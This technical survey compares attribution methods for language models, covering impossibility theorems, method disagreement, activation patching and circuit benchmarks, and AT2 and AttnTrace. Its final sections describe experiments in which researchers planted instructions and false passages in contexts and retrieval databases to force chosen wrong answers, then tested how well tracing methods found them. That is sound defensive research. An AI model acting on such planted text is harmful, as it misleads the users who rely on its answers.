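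In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on what certain attribution scores can reveal, whatever tests they pass. The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the property described earlier for integrated gradients, except that the baseline may be an average over many inputs. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

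The question is how the output responds when one feature $x_j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its real value. A user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with $x_j$ or that it falls, and must choose between them from the attribution scores alone. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of choosing the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that for every rule the user might follow,

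$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 1/2 for each, so no rule that uses only complete and linear scores can guarantee better results than chance.

A model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1 shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(1)-f(0)$. The function $f(x)=x$ gets a score of 1 and is rising at the real input. A second function rises with slope 2 from 0 to 0.75 and then falls with slope −2. It also goes from 0 to 1, so it gets the same score, but it is falling at the real input. The score cannot distinguish the two functions because it depends on the total change from the baseline. The general proof constructs such a function for any attribution score and any behaviour near the input.

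The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its real value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range the user asks about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but a set containing only linear models does not.

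For integrated gradients on text, the theorem applies to small changes in an embedding, which rarely correspond to a change of words. It does not directly cover removing a sentence, because a sentence is either present or absent. With a single source, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of removing that source. But a similar problem arises with two or more sources. In the earlier table, a Shapley value of 1/2 fits both a source whose removal destroys the answer and one whose removal changes nothing.

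A worst-case result doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that they can do so often, even for very simple models. For functions of the form $ax^n-x$ with a normally distributed $a$ and suitable baselines, the sign of the score differs from that of the slope at the real input in between a quarter and a half of cases. They also trained neural networks on tables of data and on images, then used attribution scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to random.

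A plain gradient still reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, and most attribution methods correctly describe a linear model. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question and running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. Testing the effect of a sentence in a document, for example, means rerunning the model with that sentence deleted and, if duplicates are likely, with other sentences deleted as well.

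Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for single-feature scores and a positive result for group scores. The impossibility result uses simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper contrasts these with the complex functions it says Bilodeau and colleagues assume, though their proof also uses fairly simple ones. In the question about Alice, Bob and Charlie, no three separate scores can predict the target score for every subset of the sources, but a single score of 1 for sources 1 and 2 as a pair does so exactly. However, the right groups are hard to find among the many possible ones.

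## When the two families give the same ranking

Perturbation-based and perturbation-free methods give identical scores when the function that links the sources to the target score is linear. Let $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$, with a baseline of 0 for every source. Removing source $i$ lowers $f$ by $w_ix_i$ no matter which other sources are present, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value both score it $w_ix_i$. The slope with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient times input and integrated gradients also give $w_ix_i$.

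The table compares a linear function with two functions from earlier sections. Both sources have the value 1, and each cell gives the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Method | $3x_1+x_2$ | $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ | $x_1x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Shapley values | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |

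For $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, the methods split into local and averaged ones, with one method from each family in each group. Leave-one-out and the gradient depend only on the function's behavior close to the full input, while Shapley values and integrated gradients also depend on its behavior when both sources are missing or weak.

With $x_1x_2^2$, the methods do split by family. Both perturbation-based methods score the sources equally, while both gradient methods rank $x_2$ first because gradients, unlike deletion, depend on how the output changes when sources are partially present.

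The two families match whenever the function is linear in each source separately, as $x_1x_2$ is, even if it is not linear overall. The slope with respect to one source then equals the whole change from absent to present, so gradient times input equals leave-one-out. Integrated gradients also equals the Shapley value. Suppose each source arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When source $i$ arrives at time $t$, every other source is already there with probability $t$, so the expected effect of adding source $i$ is the slope at the point $(t,\dots,t)$ on the path. Averaging this effect over $t$ gives integrated gradients, and this is also the Shapley value, because random arrival times put the sources in a random order.

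Language models don't generally meet this condition, partly because normalization makes the response to a shrinking embedding far from linear.

The size of the sources can also cause disagreement. If an answer needs two words from the same sentence, so that $f=x_1x_2$, gradient times input gives each word a score of 1 and the sentence a total of 2. Deleting either word, or the whole sentence, lowers $f$ by 1. The methods therefore agree on each word but not on the sentence, which could change the sentence's rank.

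### Measuring agreement

Most later work on this question starts from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). It reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all thought the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared.

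Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The last two columns of the table give the average value that two random rankings would reach in two of their experiments. One experiment used the top 5 of 7 facts about a criminal defendant, and the other used the top 11 words of a news text of about 44 words.

| Measure | What it counts | Chance, 5 of 7 | Chance, 11 of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
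| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ in common | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | In common and at the same rank | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | In common and with the same sign | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same rank and same sign | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.50 | 0.50 |

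Two methods that each pick their top five from seven features must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. On the news texts, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, which Krishna and colleagues describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. But two methods can choose the same 11 words and still have a rank agreement of zero if no word has the same position in both lists.

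The news classifier was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates transformers. LIME's scores had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with those of other methods, and Kernel SHAP's had 0.2 to 0.4. The four gradient methods agreed better with one another than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. The two families therefore differed, but LIME also came closer to the gradient methods than Kernel SHAP did.

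On the data about defendants, the gradient methods fell into two groups. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This can happen with a linear function such as $3x_1+x_2$. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=5$, the first pair gives scores of 3 and 1, and the second gives 3 and 5. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a change in a feature, while the second measures how much the feature's current value contributes to the output.

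Agreement also varied with the size of the units scored. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. The comparisons used different methods, so they don't isolate the effect of size. But neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so their ranking may be largely arbitrary. The same could be true of words in a sentence.

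### Agreement on large language models

Few studies directly compare the two families on current language models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) plotted integrated gradients against the measured effects of ablation for two open models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, using ten random examples for each. Including every token lowered the correlation. The paper suggests this is because most tokens have scores close to zero, so noise largely determines their order.

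Differences in how two methods order unimportant tokens can greatly lower their rank correlation. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which five matter. Two methods rank those five identically at the top and order the other 95 at random. Their rank correlation will be only about 0.14 on average, although they agree completely on the tokens that matter. A low correlation over all tokens should therefore be reported with a second measure, such as the overlap among the top five.

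In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of the two families on language models. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct multiple-choice questions and had the models write five explanations of each answer. They then checked whether the same words in the question influenced both the answer and the explanation. They measured this influence with LIME, using 500 altered inputs, and separately with integrated gradients, using 25 points on the path. Both methods used the log-probability of the whole response as their target score.

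The choice of method had a large effect on how well the model's explanations appeared to match its answers. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the larger model's attribution scores for the answer and those for an explanation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients.

Admoni and colleagues also compared how the two methods ranked the five explanations, over 10,880 questions. The methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would give the same figures. The methods may still agree about which words matter, because five explanations of one answer may be so similar that small errors in the word scores decide their order.

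Fine-tuning gave further evidence that the methods differ. When Admoni and colleagues trained a model to write explanations that matched its answers as measured by LIME, the match measured by integrated gradients improved little. Training for a match under integrated gradients likewise did little for the match under LIME. They conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance. Noise could also contribute to the disagreement, since LIME depends on random samples. If two LIME runs with different samples had a correlation of 0.5, LIME's correlation with any other method would be unlikely to exceed about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. Repeating each method on the same input would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

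Agreement was higher in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which scored 116 features from a sparse autoencoder on short film reviews. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites hidden states as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Rank correlations among SHAP, integrated gradients and a second gradient-based method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The two gradient-based methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. The weights of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the same features, correlated at most 0.04 with any of the three. The comparison ignored signs, so two methods could agree even if a feature's score was positive under one and negative under the other.

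For attention weights, the closest evidence is still the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found in recurrent networks and Oh and Schuler found in OPT-125M. Neither result establishes how well attention agrees with ablation in a current model.

### Agreement as evidence

Two methods that make unrelated mistakes are unlikely to make the same one. Suppose each of two methods finds the most important of 100 sentences 60% of the time, independently of the other, and otherwise picks one of the remaining 99 at random. They are both right in 36% of cases and pick the same wrong sentence in about 0.16%, so when they agree, they are right more than 99% of the time.

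Shared errors weaken this argument. If both methods tend to favour long sentences, they might pick the same wrong sentence in 10% of cases. Each could be right 60% of the time, but they would be right in only 78% of the cases where they agreed. Methods can share errors because they use the same baseline, insert the same filler or add up token scores in the same way. Agreement between occlusion with a mask token and integrated gradients with a mask baseline is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between methods that represent missing text differently.

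Two methods can also agree because they make the same error. For example, leave-one-out and the gradient both underrate two sources when either one alone is enough to produce the output.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds consensus between the methods to the training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. If this makes the model closer to linear, the methods may agree because their scores have become more accurate. But when training has rewarded agreement, high agreement alone doesn't show that the scores are more accurate, so they still need a separate test against measured effects.

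Disagreement is equally hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is informative only if the methods share a value function (the rule that assigns an output to each altered input), a baseline, a path and a distribution of perturbations. Plain gradients and Kernel SHAP don't meet this condition, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same scores. Sarpong and Commey's protocol for investigating a disagreement first checks that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, then compares the value functions.

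In practice, people often have no such procedure. Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Patching one activation at a time

Researchers who study model internals have checked gradient estimates against measured effects much more systematically. The sources here are internal components, such as attention heads or single neurons in the feedforward (MLP) blocks, and the researchers measure their effects with activation patching.

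Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should complete with "Spain", and a second prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona. Let $x$ be the first, *clean* prompt and $x'$ the second, *noise* prompt. For a component $n$ with activations $n(x)$ and $n(x')$, activation patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on $x'$ and store $n(x')$.
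2. Run the model on $x$, but replace $n(x)$ with $n(x')$ when the computation reaches that component.
3. Measure the change in a loss $\mathcal L$, here the negative log-probability of "Spain".

As a formula, the effect is

$$I(n)=\mathcal L\bigl(x\mid n\leftarrow n(x')\bigr)-\mathcal L(x).$$

If the loss rises sharply, the component carried information that distinguishes Barcelona from Beijing. A component that does the same thing in both prompts gets a score near zero, even if the model cannot work without it. The noise prompt therefore determines what the score measures, just as the replacement word does for text.

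Unlike an activation set to zero, the inserted activation is one the model actually produces. But the activations around it come from a different prompt, so the model's overall state may be unusual.

Patching needs a separate forward pass for each component at each token position. For a 1,024-token prompt, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. At 100 forward passes per second, patching them all would take about ten months for a single pair of prompts.

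Attribution patching, or AtP, replaces the measurement with a linear estimate:

$$\hat I(n)=\bigl(n(x')-n(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x)}{\partial n}.$$

This is gradient times input with the noise activation as the baseline and the sign reversed. The sign is reversed because the formula gives the change from moving to the baseline. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so three passes produce all 2.7 billion estimates.

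The main problem with these estimates is false negatives, which are components with a low estimate but a large real effect. Kramár and colleagues rank the components by their estimates and then measure the top ones with activation patching. This exposes any component with a high estimate and a small real effect, but a false negative may rank too low to be measured.

### Two kinds of false negative

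The first kind comes from saturation in the attention softmax. If only one key changes, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of its raw score, almost flat at both ends. Suppose a position has a raw score of 6 on the clean prompt, relative to the rest, which gives an attention weight of 99.8%. On the noise prompt the score is 0 and the weight is 50%. The weight falls by about 50 percentage points, but extrapolating from the slope at the clean score gives only 1.5. AtP would underestimate this step by a factor of more than 30.

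Kramár and colleagues fix this by running the patched query or key through the softmax to compute the new attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the steps after that. An efficient implementation does this for all queries and keys with less computation than two forward passes. In the Barcelona example on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, this fix produced most of the improvement for attention components.

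The second kind of false negative occurs when a component affects the output through several routes whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the effect through a later layer is −9, so the total is 1. If the linear approximation overstates the second effect by 11%, it estimates that effect as −9.99 and the total as 0.01, which is 100 times too small.

The fix, called GradDrop, computes the estimate again and again, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. With $L$ layers and $\hat I_\ell(n)$ for the estimate without layer $\ell$, the score is

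$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl|\hat I_\ell(n)\bigr| .$$

In the example, blocking the later layer leaves only the direct effect of 10. If the model has 32 layers, blocking the component's own layer gives 0 and blocking each of the other 30 gives 0.01. The score is then about 0.33, which is below the true effect of 1 but high enough to move the component well up the ranking. This method needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

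Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, which gives a high ratio when routes cancel. The median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. Of the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

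AtP\* combines both fixes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and compared how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the most important components. The competing methods resembled the perturbation methods for text. One patched random sets of components and compared the average effect with and without each component, and others patched whole blocks before splitting the important ones. Plain AtP did better than all of them, and AtP\* did better still. The gradient estimates were only somewhat less effective with two unrelated prompts from a large text collection. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts.

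AtP\* can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the components outside the top group and estimate each component's effect from the results. They start from the hypothesis that one of these components has an effect of at least $\theta$, and keep sampling until they can reject it. This gives an upper bound on the effect of any component AtP\* may have missed, provided that component effects roughly add up.

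Like leave-one-out, activation patching can give low scores to components that duplicate each other, and an accurate gradient estimate will reproduce those low scores.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also found good agreement, using a different kind of internal score. It computed an interaction score for each component and compared it with the measured effect of knocking that component out. On 200 sentences and five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.86 to 0.96 for effects on later MLP blocks and 0.72 to 0.86 for effects on later attention. But the paper tested only about five components per layer, chosen to cover the full range of scores. Components with widely different scores are easier to rank correctly than randomly chosen ones, so the correlation over all components may be lower.

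### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the form of attribution patching but changes the gradient. Jafari and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Arora, Wu and colleagues developed it at the same time in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). RelP multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of a simplified model. This model gives the same output on the prompt but replaces most nonlinear steps with linear ones. RelP treats normalization layers and products in the MLP block as AttnLRP does. For the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a number by a gate between 0 and 1, RelP holds the gate at its recorded value. It also holds the attention weights at their recorded values, so only the value vectors carry credit, as in CP-LRP.

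RelP avoids the problem of the saturated softmax by fixing the attention weights, which omits the effect of queries and keys. AtP\* handles the same problem by calculating that effect more accurately.

Arora, Wu and colleagues tested RelP on verb agreement with Llama-3.1-8B. Their sentence pairs change the subject, for example from "The parents" to "The parent", which changes the right verb from "are" to "is". They used 300 pairs to rank the components and 40 others to test the ranking. In the test, they kept the top components and set the rest to their average activations. If the selection is good, the model still prefers the right verb by nearly the same margin. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the top components to their averages.

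About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, although the model has about 459,000 at each token position. A selected group of components like this, with the connections between them, is called a *circuit*. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings and used one backward pass instead of ten. The two sentences in a pair have almost the same structure, so attention may go to the same places in both. RelP's success here therefore doesn't show that ignoring queries and keys is harmless in general.

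Changing the gradient in this way changes the ranking substantially. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared RelP with EAP-IG, which averages ordinary gradients over a path between the two prompts. The comparison used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. The two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

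Li and Subramani built each circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their components. At the level of single neurons, the overlap was 0.16. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

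EAP-IG and RelP are both gradient methods, so two methods from the same family can disagree widely. For most tasks, removing the circuit found by either method damaged performance more than removing a random set with the same mix of components, so two rather different circuits can both pass a removal test. This may be because a task needs many components and each method finds a different part of them, or because some components are important for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani found support for the second explanation. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuit for another task. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

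### A common benchmark for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, lets researchers compare such methods on the same models and tasks. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the right name. Not every model is tested on every task, which leaves 12 combinations.

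The test keeps the top $k$ components or connections and gives the rest the activations from a counterfactual prompt. Let $D(k)$ be how far the logit of the right answer then exceeds that of the counterfactual answer. With $K$ components in total, the faithfulness of the circuit is

$$F(k)=\frac{D(k)-D(0)}{D(K)-D(0)} .$$

A circuit that reproduces the full model's preference scores 1. The benchmark's main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of $F$ as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. Arora, Wu and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method they compared on this benchmark.

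*Matryoshka Attribution*, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), has since taken first place on the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking of the components by trial. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Turn each component's score $s_i$ into a weight $\sigma(s_i+c_k)$ between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
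3. Run the model with each activation mixed between the two prompts according to its weight.
4. Use the gradient of the result to adjust the scores, so that the highest-ranked components preserve the original answer better.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start at zero, so every component initially has the same weight $k/K$, and random values of $k$ correspond to points on the straight path between the two prompts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, the scores on average equal a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because they use the effects of mixing activations according to the current ranking, so the method combines gradients with runs on altered activations.

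The area can exceed 1 only if $F$ does, so the leaderboard score of 5.6 means that, on average, the partial circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that favour the other answer. Such a ranking is good at finding the components that promote an answer, but the resulting circuit doesn't reproduce how strongly the full model favours that answer. The method also trains on the same logit difference that the benchmark measures, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't.

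Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the score is unbounded and that large circuits dominate it. They therefore add a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit still favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their method is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component, so its advantage is much smaller than on the leaderboard.

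Arora, Acharya and colleagues also compared the rankings from different methods. The weaker gradient methods' rankings clearly differed from Matryoshka Attribution's for MLP blocks, but not for attention heads. The stronger methods, from both families, gave rankings similar to Matryoshka Attribution's. They included activation patching, AttnLRP and expected gradients, which samples random points on the path of integrated gradients. On these tasks, how well a method performed was a better guide to the ranking it gave than whether it used perturbation or gradients.

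Linear estimates may be less reliable for MLP blocks because these components are large. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and changes the hidden state at every position, whereas a head is one of several in its layer. Swapping a whole block is therefore a larger change than swapping a head, and a linear estimate becomes less reliable as the change grows. Kramár and colleagues mention the same concern about using attribution patching on whole layers. These errors can affect a circuit considerably, because some gradient methods choose mostly MLP blocks. In Li and Subramani's experiments, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits for the two Gemma 2 models.

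## Accuracy against running time in direct comparisons

AT2 and AttnTrace both combine ablation with attention weights. AT2 uses ablations once to learn which attention heads predict the effect of removing text, and needs none for a new response. AttnTrace runs the model on random parts of the context for every response, but uses the attention weights rather than changes in the target score. One comparison times both methods and eight others.

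### One coefficient for each attention head

Averaging attention gives every head equal influence on the scores, although heads have different functions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about an American football player's shortest field goal. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote that he had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, a head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the text. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, attended to apparently unrelated words.

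AT2 therefore learns a coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$ for head $h$ in layer $l$. Let $a^{(l,h)}_i$ be the attention that this head pays to source $i$, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The score of the source is

$$s_i=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{l,h}\,a^{(l,h)}_i .$$

With equal coefficients, this is average attention, which is where training starts. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it, as follows:

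1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each prompt, run the model 32 times. Each time, hide every token with a probability of one half by blocking attention to it in all layers.
3. Record the probability of each response sentence in each run and convert it to a logit.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the summed scores of the tokens still visible correlate as strongly as possible with the recorded logits.

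Doubling all the coefficients would not change the correlation in step 4. AT2's scores can therefore rank sources and compare the effects of different ablations, but they do not estimate how far the target score would fall.

### When the training pays off

Training AT2 takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. After that, attribution requires only the attention weights from the response to the sources, which AT2 can recompute from saved hidden states if the software has not stored them. Even with this recomputation, attribution on HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B was more than twice as fast as one forward pass and about eight times as fast as one backward pass.

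A surrogate model such as ContextCite needs at least 32 forward passes per response to reach accuracy similar to AT2's, so AT2 makes up for its training after about 2,000 responses. Compared with a surrogate that uses 256 ablations, AT2 does so after about 250 responses. Both figures are for whole responses, not the statements within them.

The break-even point also depends on how long the texts are. Hidden tokens still pass through the network, but ContextCite deletes sentences, so each of its runs processes only about half the text. For texts of equal length, this raises the break-even point to about 4,000 responses. If the training texts are much shorter than the documents that need explaining, it takes fewer responses to break even. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version on Dolly 15k, a general instruction dataset, using only prompts of up to 10,000 characters.

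AT2 has to be trained separately for each model, so it suits a service that explains thousands of responses from one model. Someone investigating a single strange response would do better to run the ablations directly.

### AT2 against ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied texts. They also tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For that model, the sources included the reasoning it wrote before its final answer. They used 400 examples from each dataset and measured both the linear datamodeling score (LDS) and the drop in log-probability after removing the top five sources.

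AT2 did better than average attention and gradient length, and about as well as a surrogate that used many ablations. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, although average attention was very inaccurate there. That model's most useful heads were concentrated in the middle layers, so averaging over all layers may have reduced their influence. In the other two models, the heads with large coefficients were spread more evenly across layers.

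AT2 did about as well when trained on a general dataset as when trained on the task itself, and the coefficients it learned for single tokens also worked for sentences.

The LDS favours AT2 because AT2 was trained to do what the score measures, which is to predict the effects of random ablations from summed attributions. Average attention and gradients had no such training. The test still shows that a fixed combination of attention weights can predict ablation effects on new examples, which the older disputes about attention had not settled.

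In a practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also kept only the highest-scoring passages for 4,000 HotpotQA questions and had the model answer again. The answers improved more with AT2, which they had trained on HotpotQA itself for this experiment, than with average attention or a 32-ablation surrogate. The improvement is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a passage can help the second answer without having influenced the first.

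AT2 has two limitations that better coefficients would not remove. First, like other linear formulas, it cannot represent an answer that needs two sources together. Second, it relies on attention, which helps the model compute probabilities for all possible next tokens, not only the one it writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it may attend to evidence for both, and AT2 may then credit the evidence for "dog" when the model writes "cat".

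### Attention over random parts of the context

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, address a different weakness of average attention. When several passages each lead the model to the same output, the model's attention is split among them. The weights in a head add up to one, so if $m$ tokens have identical key vectors, none of them can receive more than $1/m$. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that approaches $1/m$ as the keys become more alike, though it is loose when the keys differ a lot. In a test on HotpotQA with a fixed context length, the largest weight on any token in the planted passages fell as the number of those passages rose.

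AttnTrace reduces this competition by showing the model only some of the passages at a time:

1. Draw 40% of the passages at random.
2. Run the model on the question, these passages and the original response.
3. Average the attention from the response to each token over all heads and layers. The passage's score in this run is the mean of its five highest token averages.
4. Repeat this 30 times and average the scores, counting zero whenever a passage was left out.

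Using only five tokens helps because attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the whole sentence. If so, these full stops are informative, unlike the attention sink at the start of a prompt.

Counting zeros in step 4 adds some noise. A passage appears in 12 of the 30 runs on average, but the number typically varies by two or three. If two passages receive the same attention in each run where they appear, one that appears 15 times scores 25% higher than one that appears 12 times. Dividing by the number of appearances would avoid this.

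AttnTrace is a perturbation-based method because it runs the model on altered inputs, but its scores still depend on the assumption that attention reflects influence.

### Ten methods on the same planted texts

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on contexts where they had planted text that made the model give a chosen wrong answer. For MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, they put the same instruction in five random places in a context of about 11,200 words and divided the result into 100-word pieces. For NQ and HotpotQA, they added five false passages per question to the database from which the system retrieved 50 passages. Each method had to select five pieces or passages. The table gives precision and seconds per response for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 80 GB A100 GPUs.

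| Method | MuSiQue | Seconds | NQ | Seconds | HotpotQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.7 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
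| Shapley values, sampled | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| LIME/ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.96 | 8.5 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Random choice would have a precision of about 0.05 on MuSiQue and 0.10 on NQ, so the gradient does no better than chance on either. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in long contexts. Saturation may also be a cause, since a small change in one copy hardly affects the output when four others remain.

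The amount of text each method processes explains most of the running times on MuSiQue. Leave-one-out runs the model about 112 times on nearly the whole context, averaging 1.7 seconds per run. AttnTrace runs it 30 times on 40% of the context, which is equivalent to 12 full runs. At the same speed, those would take about 21 seconds, which is close to the measured time.

By the same reasoning, the 411 seconds for ContextCite correspond to about 480 ablations that each keep half the text. Its developers found 32 sufficient in many cases. With 32, ContextCite would take about 27 seconds, not much longer than AttnTrace, so the nearly 20-fold gap in running time partly reflects the chosen settings. Using fewer ablations might lower ContextCite's precision, but the table does not show by how much.

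AttnTrace is more precise but slower, taking about ten times as long as average attention and eight times as long as AT2 on MuSiQue. Its 30 runs are independent, so several GPUs can share them. It also uses less memory because it never processes the full context. For 30,000 tokens, it needed 39.9 GB, compared with 74.8 GB for average attention.

### Repeated evidence and divided evidence

Leave-one-out does badly in this comparison because the planted text appears five times, so removing one copy hardly changes the target score. Small fluctuations then determine which sources rank highest, however long the method takes.

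Scoring each text alone works much better when evidence is repeated, because any single copy is enough to make the wrong answer likely. It is also fast, taking 4.2 seconds on MuSiQue, because its runs together cover the context only once.

TracLLM, which searches the context by repeatedly splitting it into groups, has the same precision on MuSiQue as this simple method but takes almost 100 times as long. One of the scores TracLLM combines measures the effect of each text on its own, and that score may account for most of its success here. The rest of its computation is useful when sources have an effect only in combination.

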